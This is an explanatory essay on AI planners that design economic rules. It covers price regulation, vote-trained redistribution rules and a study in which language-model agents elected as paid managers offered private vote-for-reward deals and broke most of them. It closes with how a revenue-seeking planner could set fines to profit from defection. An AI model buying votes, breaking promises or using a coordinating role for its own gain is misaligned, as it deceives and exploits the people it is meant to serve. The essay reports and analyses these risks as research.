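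A participation constraint protects only the parties it covers. Yan and colleagues simulated a market in which four firms sold similar products and the regulator weighted them in the ratio 1:10:13:4. Each firm kept its baseline profit, but all four prices rose, one of them from 3.26 to 4.23. Yan and colleagues see this as a possible way to control prices without harming companies, but the regulator's goal did not include customers, who also had no right to refuse. When the researchers added a pollution penalty to the goal in a similar market, production fell, again without reducing the firms' profits.

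### Letting people vote on the rule

A designer can ask the people affected which outcome they prefer instead of choosing a formula. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win people's votes. Groups of four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them.

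The researchers compared the learned rule with three others, which they named after positions in political philosophy. Suppose the richer player receives 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others receive 2 each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
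| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Training the planner with live players would have taken too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. The planner learned to win the votes of these simulated players. New groups of people then played one game under the learned rule and one under a rival, and voted for the rule they wanted in a final paid game. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

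| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The learned rule paid players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal groups, where the three poorer players started with only 2 or 4 coins each. It won 47 per cent of the votes in those groups, and the difference between the two rules was not statistically significant.

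Its advantage over the rule trained on selfish players came from groups with unequal endowments. In those groups, the rival rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, and the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. A planner that served only the majority's immediate interest would therefore have been less popular, even where most voters were poorer.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Among 244 new players, 63 per cent preferred the learned rule to the referees' divisions. The referees had given the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

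Even with voting, the designer still influences the goal. The researchers decided whom to recruit, which rules to compare and how to count the votes. They acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in this game because the disadvantaged players are the majority. They suggest changing the planner's objective to protect minorities, much as laws often do, but somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly.

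A later method from Tacchetti and colleagues leaves fewer of these choices to researchers. People first compare two versions of a random rule. The researchers train a planner on the votes, have new players compare two versions of the rule it learned, and repeat the process. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed, and the researchers had not needed to choose any rival rules for training.

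People may also prefer a rule that earns them less. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise players' total earnings, without using votes. The planner distributed a shared pool of 200 units among four people, who could keep their share or return some of it. Whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent, up to the pool's limit. In the first experiment, with 160 groups, the planner's players earned about 150 per cent more than players under the best of three simple rules. The planner stopped giving to people who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

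The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on what the planner had learned. The rule divided the pool almost equally when the pool was nearly full, and otherwise gave more to those who had returned more. A retrained version of the planner earned players more in total than this rule, but divided the gains less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again.

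These preferences came from a questionnaire about the rule people had just played under, not from a vote between two rules they had tried. The researchers had also explained how the simple rule worked, but told the planner's players only that it aimed to make them as much money as possible. The preference might therefore reflect the better explanation more than the rule itself. Either way, the planner was not popular, even though its players earned more in total.

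### Managers that want to keep their job

All these planners pursued the goal researchers gave them. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave the central role to an agent with its own earnings to protect. Groups of five language-model agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was then divided equally. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own total earnings.

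One agent, the manager, could see what everyone contributed and could spend tokens to raise or lower another agent's earnings by 3 per token. In most of the experiments, the group elected a manager every five rounds, and candidates could send private messages to voters.

In one experiment, the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, or 25 per term. Giving a reward of 3 tokens cost the manager only 1, so the manager could repay several supporters and still profit. The table shows how often agents offered private deals, such as a reward for a vote, when the job was unpaid and when it was paid.

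| Model | Deals offered per 100 turns, unpaid manager | Deals offered per 100 turns, paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models began offering deals only when the job was paid, and two had already offered them without pay. Agents often broke these deals, fulfilling only 18 per cent of those that the researchers could trace from vote to reward.

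Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept the same manager in all 27 elections, and mixed-model groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Agents who opposed the incumbent split their votes among several challengers. A long-serving manager isn't necessarily a bad one, though, and groups managed by Claude were among the highest earners.

Managers probably helped some groups cooperate, but the headline comparison exaggerates their effect. Grok contributed in 16 per cent of turns with neither a manager nor communication, and in every turn with both. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish, but in a separate test communication alone raised Grok's figure to 95 per cent. Groups that mixed models provide a fairer comparison, because they could communicate whether or not they had a manager. Removing the manager reduced cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage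 points in every mixed group that included Qwen, and made almost no difference in the mixed group without Qwen.

The numbers are also imprecise, because Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and reported no measure of variation. They used a language model to help classify private messages and have not checked its classifications against human judgement. The results also vary so much between models that they don't predict how another model would behave. They do show that agents can treat a manager's job as a prize to bargain over, even though its official purpose is to make the group cooperate.

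### Concentrated power

A central party powerful enough to make others cooperate can also use that power for its own benefit. Suppose a platform keeps the fines it collects in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1. With a fine of 1.1 for defecting, both agents learn to cooperate and the platform collects nothing. With a fine of 0.9, defecting still earns each agent 0.1 more than cooperating, so both defect. Each is left with 0.1 per round, while the platform collects 1.8. A planner trained to maximise revenue would choose the lower fine, which it could find with the same learning methods used to maximise welfare.

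Yan and colleagues' rule that payments must add up to zero would remove this motive, because the platform couldn't keep the fines. But the rule wouldn't stop a platform from favouring its own agents over other companies' agents. The right to leave would limit this only if the other companies had somewhere else to trade.

Tacchetti and colleagues discuss the wider fear of "algocracy", in which machines rather than voters set society's rules. They reply that AI-designed rules are still mostly proofs of concept, and that researchers themselves warn against using them for matters such as redistributing wealth. They add that studying such rules can reveal their dangers. Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government" in their 2022 study. They want AI to help develop policies and elected representatives to decide whether to implement them.

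That division of labour works for a tax law, which a parliament can debate before it takes effect. It is harder to apply to a planner like MetaGrad, which revises its payments after every episode. People could still vote on the planner's goal and limit what it may charge, but they couldn't approve each payment in advance.

They would also need to understand what the planner was doing. Koster and colleagues gave their vote-winning planner no memory, so its rule was simple enough to show in a chart. Their 2025 planner had a memory and was much harder to explain, so they wrote a simpler rule to approximate it. Tacchetti and colleagues regard this conflict between power and transparency as unsolved, and argue that social policies need transparency to be legitimate.

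Letting the agents vote would not be a safe substitute for letting people vote, because an owner with three of the five agents in a group could decide every election, and owners can easily make more copies of their agents.

Removing the central planner doesn't necessarily spread power more evenly. An agent skilled at opponent shaping can exploit a partner that keeps learning, and a rich owner can pay other people's agents to serve the owner's interests. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that opponent shaping and payments between agents could do more harm than good, and it won't fund work on them when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. A central planner is at least easier to identify and regulate, if outsiders can inspect its rules and replace it.
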